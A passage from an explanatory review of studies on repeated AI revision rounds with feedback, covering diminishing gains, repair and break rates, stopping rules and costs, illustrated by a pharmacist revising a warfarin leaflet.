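When the prompt asked for a "more novel and surprising" idea, most of the useful change came early. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 first proposed swarms of small sensors to map ocean currents, which an AI judge scored 6 out of 10 for originality and 5 for feasibility. After two rounds, the proposal involved "quantum-entangled organisms" and scored 9 and 1. Nine more rounds made the idea stranger, with draft 9 describing the ocean as deleted browser history, but the scores stayed the same. Requests for a more practical idea worked better, and Claude's proposals had almost perfect scores for clarity and feasibility by draft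 7.

Code usually worked best in the first draft. After that, the share of programs that passed their tests fell quickly, and with vague prompts the programs grew to as much as 40 times their original length. A program that passed its tests could still have become worse in other ways. Llama's solution to one plotting task passed in draft 0, failed in drafts 4 and 5, and passed again in draft 11, but its readability score fell from 8 to 2.

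Mathematics was the exception. Averaged over the prompts, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%, and most of the new solutions appeared in the last five rounds. Only the prompt to explain each step in more detail raised accuracy consistently from round to round.

The size of Llama's gain is hard to accept without a further check. Llama is a small model from 2024, yet its final accuracy on olympiad-level problems was about 82% with the prompt for more detail. A Gemini model marked all 12 drafts of a run together, which may have influenced the marks for the later ones. Still, writing out more steps could plausibly give a model more chances to find its mistake.

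### Self-revision and people's second thoughts

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* compared how people and five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, revise their own answers. Each answered a question, then saw the answer again and could change it. On a task of matching a mathematics answer to the reasoning behind it, average human accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.3%, and that of the other four models fell by 0.1 to 1.4 points. On a task of guessing a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review, people's errors shrank and every model's grew.

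The people were crowd workers without special expertise and revised only once, so the comparison cannot show how well an expert would do on a third or fourth reading. The prompt also asked for agreement or disagreement with the earlier answer, which may have encouraged needless changes. On the film reviews, a more neutral prompt reduced the harm but did not remove it.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revised their answers to the mathematics task in up to five passes. Any gain came almost entirely from the first revision. This was also true when the model saw two of its own answers or an answer from the other model. Newer models did not improve after a single revision. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

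The paper's explanation is that a model learns nothing new from its own answer. If x is the question, Y the correct answer and ŷ the model's first attempt, then

I(Y; ŷ | x) = 0

Once the input x is known, the model's answer ŷ provides no further information about Y, because the model produced ŷ from x, its fixed parameters and chance. Telling the model that ŷ is wrong does add information. When told only whether each first answer was right or wrong, all five models scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with self-revision.

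The argument has a limit, because a model may need more time to work rather than more information. The wording of a mathematics problem already determines its answer, but a model may need several attempts to work it out. DeepSeek's 18-point gain without feedback in Alexander's experiment probably came from this kind of extra work. Repeated self-revision is more likely to help if the model could find the fault with more work than if it lacks a fact, such as the clinic's new address.

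### When an AI reviewer scores the rounds

Several systems use a model's own scores to decide whether its drafts are improving. In *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote economics papers and reviewed them in a separate role. Over 12 runs, the average score rose from 4.8 out of 10 for the first draft to 5.9 for the second and 6.3 for the last, though the number of rounds varied. People chose the research question and decided whether to publish, but did not comment on or score the drafts.

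*MARGEN* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in much the same way for market reports. The model's average marks for 20 reports rose from about 7 for clarity and 8 for layout to 10 for both within three reviews. The model could see its earlier reviews and the writer's replies, and these signs that a draft had been revised may have raised its marks. To test this, Koshkin and colleagues had the model compare pairs of drafts without telling it which came later, and it still preferred the later ones. That makes the improvement more believable, but the same model did both the marking and the comparing, and the two human markers saw only the final reports.

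Neither paper includes a retry without feedback, and further improvement can't be detected once a draft scores 10. The curves show that a model quickly comes to approve of the drafts, but they are weak evidence that a specialist would approve at the same point.

In *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (Park, 2025), a model evaluated and revised 30,000 answers, but only 11,686 of the final versions (39%) scored higher than the first. Park used only these as training data, so anyone who looked at that data alone would think that revision always worked. Park also found that complete rewrites often lost parts that had been right, and changed the method to revise only selected passages.

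### The rounds side by side

The gains below are on different scales, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Study | Source of feedback | Measure | Rounds | Gain in first round | Gain in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Models with a rubric | Average score, latest draft | 2 | 13 points | 5 points |
| Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, length | Program | Share passed so far | 8 | 27.2 points | 0 |
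| Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash, length | Program | Share passed so far | 8 | 5.5 points | 2.3 points |
| Javaji and colleagues, Llama, mathematics | Same general prompt each time | Accuracy, latest draft | 11 | 33.6 points over all rounds | Most new solutions came in the last five |
| *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, mathematics | None | Accuracy for the first revision, then information gained, latest draft | Up to 5 | −1.4 to +0.5 points | Near zero |
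| Zhu and Wang | Same model as the writer | Mark out of 10, latest draft | Varied | 1.1 | 0.4 over all later rounds |
| Koshkin and colleagues | Same model as the writer | Mark out of 10, latest draft | Up to 3 reviews | About 3 for clarity and 2 for layout over all rounds | Marks reached the maximum |
| Park | Mainly the model's own evaluation | Final answer against first | Varied | 39% of final answers scored higher | No separate figure |

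No row has feedback from a human expert. The program's comments were more complete than a pharmacist's would be, and the general prompts were much less useful.

### Why the gains shrink

Gains would shrink even if every round were equally good. If r is the repair rate, b the break rate and mₜ the share of requirements that draft t meets, then

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + r(1 − mₜ) − b·mₜ

As the draft improves, each round has fewer faults to repair and more good material to damage. The two effects balance when m = r / (r + b), and further rounds then do not improve the draft on average.

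In the leaflet's first round, r was 0.625 and b was about 0.167. At those rates, the leaflet would level off with 15.8 of the 20 requirements met. Starting from 12, the first three rounds would add 3.0, 0.6 and 0.1 requirements. If the break rate were half as high, the leaflet would level off at 17.6. The real draft 2 met 18, so the second round must have repaired a larger share of the faults than the first, had a lower break rate, or both.

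In practice, the repair rate usually falls too, because the easy faults get repaired first. Suppose four of the leaflet's eight faults each have an 80% chance of repair in any round, and the other four have a 10% chance. Even if the revisions do no damage, the first round repairs 3.6 faults on average, the second 1.0 and the third about 0.5. After three rounds, nearly all the remaining faults are hard ones.

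The marks for separate criteria fit this pattern. In Zhu and Wang's runs, clarity rose by 2.1 points on a 10-point scale and novelty by 0.3. A model can rewrite an unclear paragraph, but a more original finding may require a different research question. In Alexander's experiment, GPT-6 Luna's score for cross-references rose from 57% to 85%, while its score for the discussion rose only from 78% to 83%.

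Fixing some of the remaining faults requires information the model does not have, such as the clinic's phone number. Fixing others requires restructuring the leaflet. If the urgent warnings are scattered, the model has to move text in several sections to bring them together, and each move can separate a warning from its explanation. A late comment of this kind may therefore be less likely than an early one to succeed and more likely to do damage.

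A further round can do more damage than repair, as GPT-4.1's second round of process-level feedback did in Sabharwal and colleagues' experiment. In Alexander's experiment, the number of runs that got worse nearly doubled from the first round to the second. Feedback helped writers repair more projects that would not run, but they also broke more working ones, and 79% of the final projects ran, compared with 80% without feedback. Most of that breakage happened when a model ran out of time or tool calls in the middle of a change.

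### When later rounds still pay

Late rounds can be worthwhile when the comments are precise, the target is easy to check and the model is still making progress. DeepSeek's length runs met all three conditions. A leaflet that has to fit on one page might justify several rounds of cutting, because the pharmacist can measure the excess each time and the model can get closer with each round.

Further rounds also help when each one brings information that the model has not used yet. In RefineBench, where the comments named every failed requirement, Claude Opus 4.1 gained another 17 points after the first round. In the Seq@K experiments with informed critics, Claude Opus 4.7 made most of its improvement in later rounds. If the pharmacist had time for only five comments on draft 0, a second round on the other three faults partly completes the work of the first.

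A poor first draft leaves more room for improvement, but only if the model can use the feedback. In Alexander's experiment, Haiku and GLM both started very low, and feedback raised Haiku's final score by 37 points but GLM's by only 5. The quality of the feedback also mattered. Haiku's final projects scored 45% when Opus had graded its work and 36% when Haiku had graded its own.

A weak reviewer may be worse than none when the draft is already good. GPT-6 Sol's projects finished at 95% with Opus as the grader and 91% with Haiku, compared with an average of 92% without feedback. Each pair had only three runs, so the differences are suggestive at best.

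Long chats probably reduced what the later rounds added in Choi and colleagues' ten-turn logic puzzles, and complete rewrites probably did the same in Chen and colleagues' three rounds of research reports. A third round might therefore add more with a fresh session and limited edits, but neither experiment tested that with an expert.

### Human experts beyond the second round

Very little of this evidence follows human experts past one or two rounds. In UpBench, human reviewers gave a second round of comments only to Claude Sonnet 4, which then made a third attempt. The urologists and cancer specialists who criticised medical answers stopped after one round. Choi and colleagues' participants worked on their summaries for up to 90 minutes, but they rated the methods as a whole, so we can't tell from their ratings what each further comment added.

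Pan and colleagues came closer to a long human-marked curve, with people marking college essays over five rounds, but a model wrote the comments.

An expert's later rounds could go better or worse than the simulated ones. A pharmacist who has seen three drafts knows which mistakes the model tends to make and can write more exact comments, or type the last few corrections directly. But the pharmacist may also be tired by then and skim the passages that were right last time. A simulated critic with the full rubric does not get tired, but it also does not add requirements partway through, as a pharmacist might after noticing that the leaflet needs something nobody had thought of.

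A direct test would have specialists comment on the same documents for four or five rounds, while other specialists graded every draft without knowing which round it came from. For comparison, some documents would be revised for the same number of rounds without comments. Until someone runs such a test, the gains of 13 points and then 5 show that returns can shrink quickly, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much a pharmacist's second round would add.

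## Deciding when to stop

The pharmacist can't reliably predict how much the next round will improve the leaflet, so they have to judge from its revision history whether the likely improvement justifies the time spent writing comments and rereading the whole leaflet.

### The limit on improvement

With a constant repair rate r and break rate b, the share of requirements met, m, settles at the limit m* = r / (r + b). The same two rates determine how quickly it gets there:

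mₜ₊₁ − m* = (1 − r − b)(mₜ − m*)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − r − b. The table shows the results for a leaflet that initially meets 12 of its 20 requirements, with a repair rate of 50% and two break rates.

| Version | Break rate 5% | Break rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 0 | 12.0 (60%) | 12.0 (60%) |
| Draft 1 | 15.4 (77%) | 13.6 (68%) |
| Draft 2 | 16.9 (85%) | 14.1 (70%) |
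| Draft 3 | 17.6 (88%) | 14.2 (71%) |
| Limit | 18.2 (91%) | 14.3 (71%) |

The leaflet with the higher break rate stops improving sooner, even though it is much worse. A flat score therefore doesn't mean that a draft is nearly finished. If a draft starts above the score at which it would level off, revising it makes it worse.

Preventing damage can help more than following comments better. At the 20% break rate, raising the repair rate from 50% to 80% would raise the limit from 14.3 requirements to 16, while halving the break rate would raise it to 16.7. If the pharmacist restored every lost passage after each round, the break rate would in effect be zero, and with a 50% repair rate the leaflet would meet 16, 18 and then 19 requirements in successive rounds.

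These rates are illustrative, and real rates change over time. A single careless rewrite can raise the break rate sharply. The warfarin leaflet's scores don't follow either column.

A good draft leaves little room for damage. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows that a round helps only if

r > b × m / (1 − m)

For another round to help on average, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the break rate when a draft meets 75% of its requirements, and more than 19 times when it meets 95%. If the leaflet meets 19 of 20 requirements and the break rate is above 1 in 19, another round will break more than it repairs on average, even if it is certain to repair the last fault.

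### How well the formula fits

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates for 11 models by asking each question a second time without feedback. They call 1 − b the confidence level and r the critique score. The table gives percentages for four of the models on grade-school mathematics. The last column is r / (r + b), calculated from their figures.

| Model | Right at first | Break rate | Repair rate | Right after one round | Implied limit |
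|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 8.3 | 44.9 | 78.1 | 84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 4.4 | 33.8 | 84.0 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 3.2 | 23.9 | 92.1 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 60.9 | 58 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest break rate of the four models but still lost accuracy, because its initial accuracy was above its limit. Changing the prompt could change the rates, but usually improved one rate and worsened the other. Across three sets of questions, urging Llama3-8B in the prompt to look for errors raised its average repair rate from 29% to 49%, but also its break rate from 9% to 32%.

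Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, then used the rates from one round to predict accuracy over five. They tested eight models and eight sets of questions, though not every combination, and judged the fit by plotting the predicted and measured curves together. The curves matched closely, and Llama3-8B's two rates stayed almost constant. When the researchers set this model's initial accuracy at different levels between 0% and 100%, it ended up at the same accuracy each time. With the prompt "Are you sure?", its accuracy moved toward a limit below its starting point, so it got worse with each round.

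The fit is good partly because the design left little that could change the rates. In every round, the model saw only its latest answer and the same prompt. A pharmacist's comments, by contrast, differ from round to round, and Yang and colleagues did not test outside feedback.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* that with constant rates like these, the formula cannot produce a curve that rises and later falls. In one of their tests, the share of correct answers rose from 45% to 87% in two rounds and then fell to 12% by the sixth. They caused the fall deliberately by switching to an unsuitable prompt in round 3, but a badly aimed comment could also change the rates partway through. The level at which revision stopped helping ranged from 29% to 95% across their settings, so no fixed number of rounds would suit them all.

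The rates also depend on the whole setup, not just the model. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after reading another model's solutions. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 answers and spoiled 114 after reading Mistral's solutions. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 and spoiled 10. A pharmacist therefore cannot apply a published study's rates to the leaflet.

The formula is most useful as a reason to count repairs and breaks separately. *SEPAL* (2026) does this for a system in which a team of models revises its answers after criticism. In the first round, 6.5% of answers changed from wrong to right and 3.2% from right to wrong. By the fourth, the totals were 7.8% and 4.1%, so three more rounds added only 0.4 percentage points to accuracy. That gain is an average across tasks; the later rounds raised accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions but lowered it on a set of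 harder reasoning problems.

### What a round has to be worth

Expert feedback pays for itself when the finished work is worth more than the extra cost divided by the extra chance of success. Yi and colleagues write this break-even value as

V* = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

where c₁ and s₁ are the cost and the chance of success without the expert, and c₂ and s₂ are the same figures with the expert.

For the cost of a review, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, give an average of 109 minutes and $86. GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well models do professional tasks. On UpBench, a round of comments raised Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate by 11.5 percentage points. Combining the two figures gives

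V* = $86 / 0.115 ≈ $748

That covers one review of each job, but someone also has to review the revised versions. Claude made a second attempt at about half of the jobs, and reviewing those attempts raises the average cost to about $128 and the break-even value to about $1,120.

Once the first review is over, its cost no longer affects whether to continue, because the money has already been spent. About 23% of Claude's second attempts passed, so another $86 review is worthwhile if the finished job is worth more than about $370.

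These dollar figures are only an example. GDPval's tasks take a professional seven hours on average, whereas UpBench's jobs were simple, and a reviewer could check each criterion in a minute or two. If a review took 30 minutes at the same hourly rate, the first break-even value would fall from $748 to about $206. If a retry without comments would have produced half of Claude's gain, the job would have to be worth twice as much to justify the comments.

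The formula also gives a failed job a value of zero, but a leaflet with the wrong dose is much worse than no leaflet. The pharmacist therefore has to review every leaflet before patients see it, and then decide whether to correct any faults by hand or send the leaflet back to the model.

Patwardhan and colleagues consider a similar choice, in which an expert tries the model a set number of times and then does the work personally if no attempt is good enough. Let R be the time needed to prepare and check another attempt, H the time needed to finish by hand, and p the chance that the attempt succeeds. Trying again saves time on average only if

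p > R / H

If a review takes 109 minutes and could save seven hours of work, the chance of success, p, must be above 26% for another round to save time on average. If a leaflet has two small faults that the pharmacist could correct in 20 minutes, and another round takes 30, R is larger than H, so another round would waste time even if it were certain to succeed.

The earlier table shows how soon that point can come. Suppose each round takes the pharmacist 30 minutes and correcting one fault by hand takes 10. At the 5% break rate, the first round takes about 9 minutes per requirement gained, the second 20 and the third 44, so only the first is quicker than editing by hand. At the 20% break rate, even the first round takes 19 minutes per requirement gained.

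The pharmacist spends much of each 30-minute round rereading the whole leaflet, which takes about as long after one comment as after eight. Skipping this would make another round much quicker, but could let an error through. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) weighs this kind of risk by dividing the time saved by the added chance of error. In an experiment it discusses, consultants worked on a problem chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those who used GPT-4 finished 6.8 minutes sooner but were 13.9 percentage points less likely to be right, so using it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer would take less than 49 minutes to find and correct. If skipping the rereading saves the pharmacist 20 minutes and adds a 10% chance of missing a serious error, it is worthwhile only if that error would do less harm than losing 200 minutes, and a bleed caused by a double dose of warfarin would do far more.

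### A stopping procedure

The best time to settle the stopping rule is before reading draft 0, when there is no half-finished work to defend. A workable rule has four steps.

1. List the requirements that every accepted leaflet must meet, such as correct doses and all the signs of bleeding, and decide how many of the others are enough.
2. Mark draft 0 twice, preferably with two people working separately, and note how far the totals differ. This is the marking noise.
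3. After each round, mark the whole leaflet and compare it with the best version so far. Replace that version only if the new one keeps every essential requirement and either gains an essential one or improves the total by more than the marking noise.
4. Stop when a version is acceptable, when a round brings no real gain, when the model breaks the same requirement twice, or when the time set aside runs out.

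Yi and colleagues set out a similar loop for UpBench, with a limit on attempts, a budget for reviews and an optional stop if the score does not rise above the previous one. Comparing each score with the best so far is safer, because a draft can improve after a bad round and still be worse than an earlier version.

The last version is often not the best. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises research papers over five rounds, at about $65 and nine hours of computing per paper. An AI reviewer initially gave one paper a 5, then scored its revisions 4, 3, 6, 7 and 6. Another paper started at 6, fell to 4 for two rounds, returned to 6 and finished at 4, so no revision scored higher than the original. The final versions of three other papers also scored lower than earlier ones.

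Experts disagree about quality, which makes their marks noisy. In GDPval, two professionals comparing the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time, so one person's impression that draft 2 is better than draft 1 is weak evidence. The pharmacist can be more confident about a single concrete requirement, such as including storage instructions, because anyone can check whether the draft meets it.

Wu and colleagues tested a rule for stopping revision and a margin by which a new version had to beat the best one so far to replace it. The rule used eight automatic checks to estimate whether an answer was right, and stopped when another revision would probably do more harm than good. In a test designed to make revision harmful, 70.0% of a small Qwen model's first answers were right. Five compulsory rounds reduced that to 11.6%, while the rule stopped after an average of 0.72 rounds and reached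 72.2%. That was not significantly better than leaving the answers alone, so the rule's main benefit was avoiding damage. Where revision helped, five rounds raised the share of right answers from 74.0% to 87.5%. The rule stopped a little early and reached 84.5%.

The rule needed a checker that could tell right answers from wrong ones. With a checker that barely could, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. A simpler method kept the old answer unless the new one got at least five more approvals out of eight, and accuracy stayed at 79.3%. Choosing the answer with the most approvals, without requiring that margin, was 45 points less accurate. The models were small and the conditions were deliberately bad, but the result supports keeping the old leaflet when a reviewer is unsure about the new one.

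The size of the edits is a convenient but possibly unreliable substitute for marking when deciding when to stop. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times without feedback. The changes shrank rapidly, following an exponential curve. They suggest stopping when two revisions in a row each change less than 2% of the text and alter its length by less than 3%. At the model's default settings, the abstracts reached that point after about 2.4 revisions on average. An AI judge assessed ten of the abstracts and preferred the final version each time.

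This rule can save pointless rounds of self-revision, but it detects only that the model has stopped changing the text. A two-page leaflet can stop changing while it still gives the wrong dose, and correcting "twice a week" to "once a week" would alter far less than 2% of the text.

The warfarin leaflet shows why counting the requirements met is not enough. If the hospital accepted any leaflet that met 18 requirements, the pharmacist would stop at draft 2, even though its list of the signs of bleeding is incomplete. Under the four steps, that essential fault justifies a third round. Draft 3 then loses the storage instructions again, which triggers the rule on repeated breakage, so the pharmacist stops sending the leaflet back and finishes draft 2 by hand.

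### Editing by hand or starting again

If the best version meets the standard, the pharmacist can accept it and leave minor points of style alone. If a few definite faults remain, editing by hand is usually the best way to finish.

The closest evidence comes from leaflets on temporomandibular disorders, which affect the jaw joint and surrounding muscles. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, Han, Shi and Dai (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite Chinese texts on 15 topics. Two specialists edited the AI drafts and also wrote their own versions from the original texts. Three other clinicians rated accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote each version. Actionability is the percentage of points met on a checklist of whether readers can tell what to do.

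| Version | Accuracy | Actionability | Specialist's time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.15 | 16.7% | Not measured |
| AI draft | 3.23 | 95.6% | None |
| Specialist's rewrite | 4.48 | 46.7% | 18.5 minutes |
| AI draft edited by specialist | 4.49 | 95.6% | 5.1 minutes |

The specialists corrected the AI drafts without losing their clear instructions, and reported that this took 72% less time than their own rewrites. For the warfarin leaflet, a few minutes of editing might therefore achieve more than another round. However, the specialists logged their own times, and may have edited faster because they worked on the same topics twice. The edited texts also averaged about 1,300 characters longer than the AI drafts, which is a lot to add in five minutes. The gap in actionability arose partly because the model was prompted for step-by-step advice and the specialists were not asked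 for it.

Han and colleagues did not compare hand editing with sending comments back to the model, so their study cannot show which is quicker. Editing also did not make every leaflet safe. The edited acupuncture leaflet still scored only 4.0 for accuracy.

Starting over makes more sense when a single problem causes faults throughout the document. If the model wrote the leaflet for nurses instead of its intended readers, nearly every sentence will need work, and correcting them one at a time could leave a mixture of two styles. The pharmacist can add the right audience and the important corrections to the original instructions, then ask for a new draft 0.

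A new draft also avoids carrying over damage from earlier revisions. In the test by Wu and colleagues, accuracy fell to 12% with repeated revision, but generating separate answers with the same budget kept it between 47% and 85%. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* likewise recommends using computing time for independent answers or outside checks rather than repeated self-revision. Still, a new leaflet can contain new mistakes, so the pharmacist has to read all of it and should keep the best old version for comparison.

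### Moving comments into the standing instructions

Comments that recur from one leaflet to the next, such as a correction to the missed-dose advice, belong in the standing instructions.

Urquhart, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, developed a prompt for summarizing intensive-care notes at an Irish hospital. Clinicians commented on a summary of one patient's stay, and the team revised the prompt in response. When the clinicians found irrelevant detail, for example, the team added a request for a "concise" summary. They then regenerated that summary to confirm that it had improved, and every earlier summary to check that the change had not made it worse. The team repeated the process five times, using notes from five stays.

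On six new stays, the best system, based on GPT-4, scored only 41.5% for including the events that clinicians had listed as important, even though the clinicians had picked the best of three summaries for each stay. The models date from 2023 and some of the notes ran to 61,000 words, so a current model could do much better. But the team did not test the original prompt on the new stays, so it is unclear whether the changes to it helped there. Some changes may have suited only the five familiar cases, and asking for concise summaries could have led the models to omit important events.

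In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of revising their prompt. GPT-4o wrote questions that patients could ask a doctor about their laboratory results, and three family physicians rated them. The first prompt produced 126 questions for three patients, and the physicians judged 90.5% of them clinically valid. The team then told the model to focus on abnormal results, link them to the patient's conditions, use simple language and write no more than 20 questions per patient. The physicians judged all 60 new questions for the same patients valid, and the average rating for clinical appropriateness rose from 3.98 to 4.41 out of 5.

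Part of that gain may have come from the limit of 20, since the model could leave out its weaker questions without writing better ones. For the third prompt, the team added more explicit steps and examples of good and bad questions. All three physicians rated 120 questions from each of the last two prompts, and none of their ratings changed significantly.

The physicians also disagreed about the quality of the questions. Two judged at least 97% of them valid under both prompts, while the third judged 71% valid under the first prompt and 74% under the second. On the five-point scales, agreement among the three was poor and sometimes no better than chance. A small improvement would have been hard to detect, so changing the prompt again probably wouldn't have been worth their time until they had agreed on a standard.

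The pharmacist can follow the same method with a few leaflets. After adding the missed-dose rule to the standing instructions, the pharmacist regenerates some earlier leaflets to check that the rule hasn't made them worse, then tries the instructions on a medicine that wasn't used to develop them. Corrections that apply to only one drug should stay out of the standing instructions. The advice to eat a steady amount of green vegetables is right for warfarin, but it would be a needless restriction in a leaflet on apixaban, a newer anticoagulant that does not work through vitamin K.
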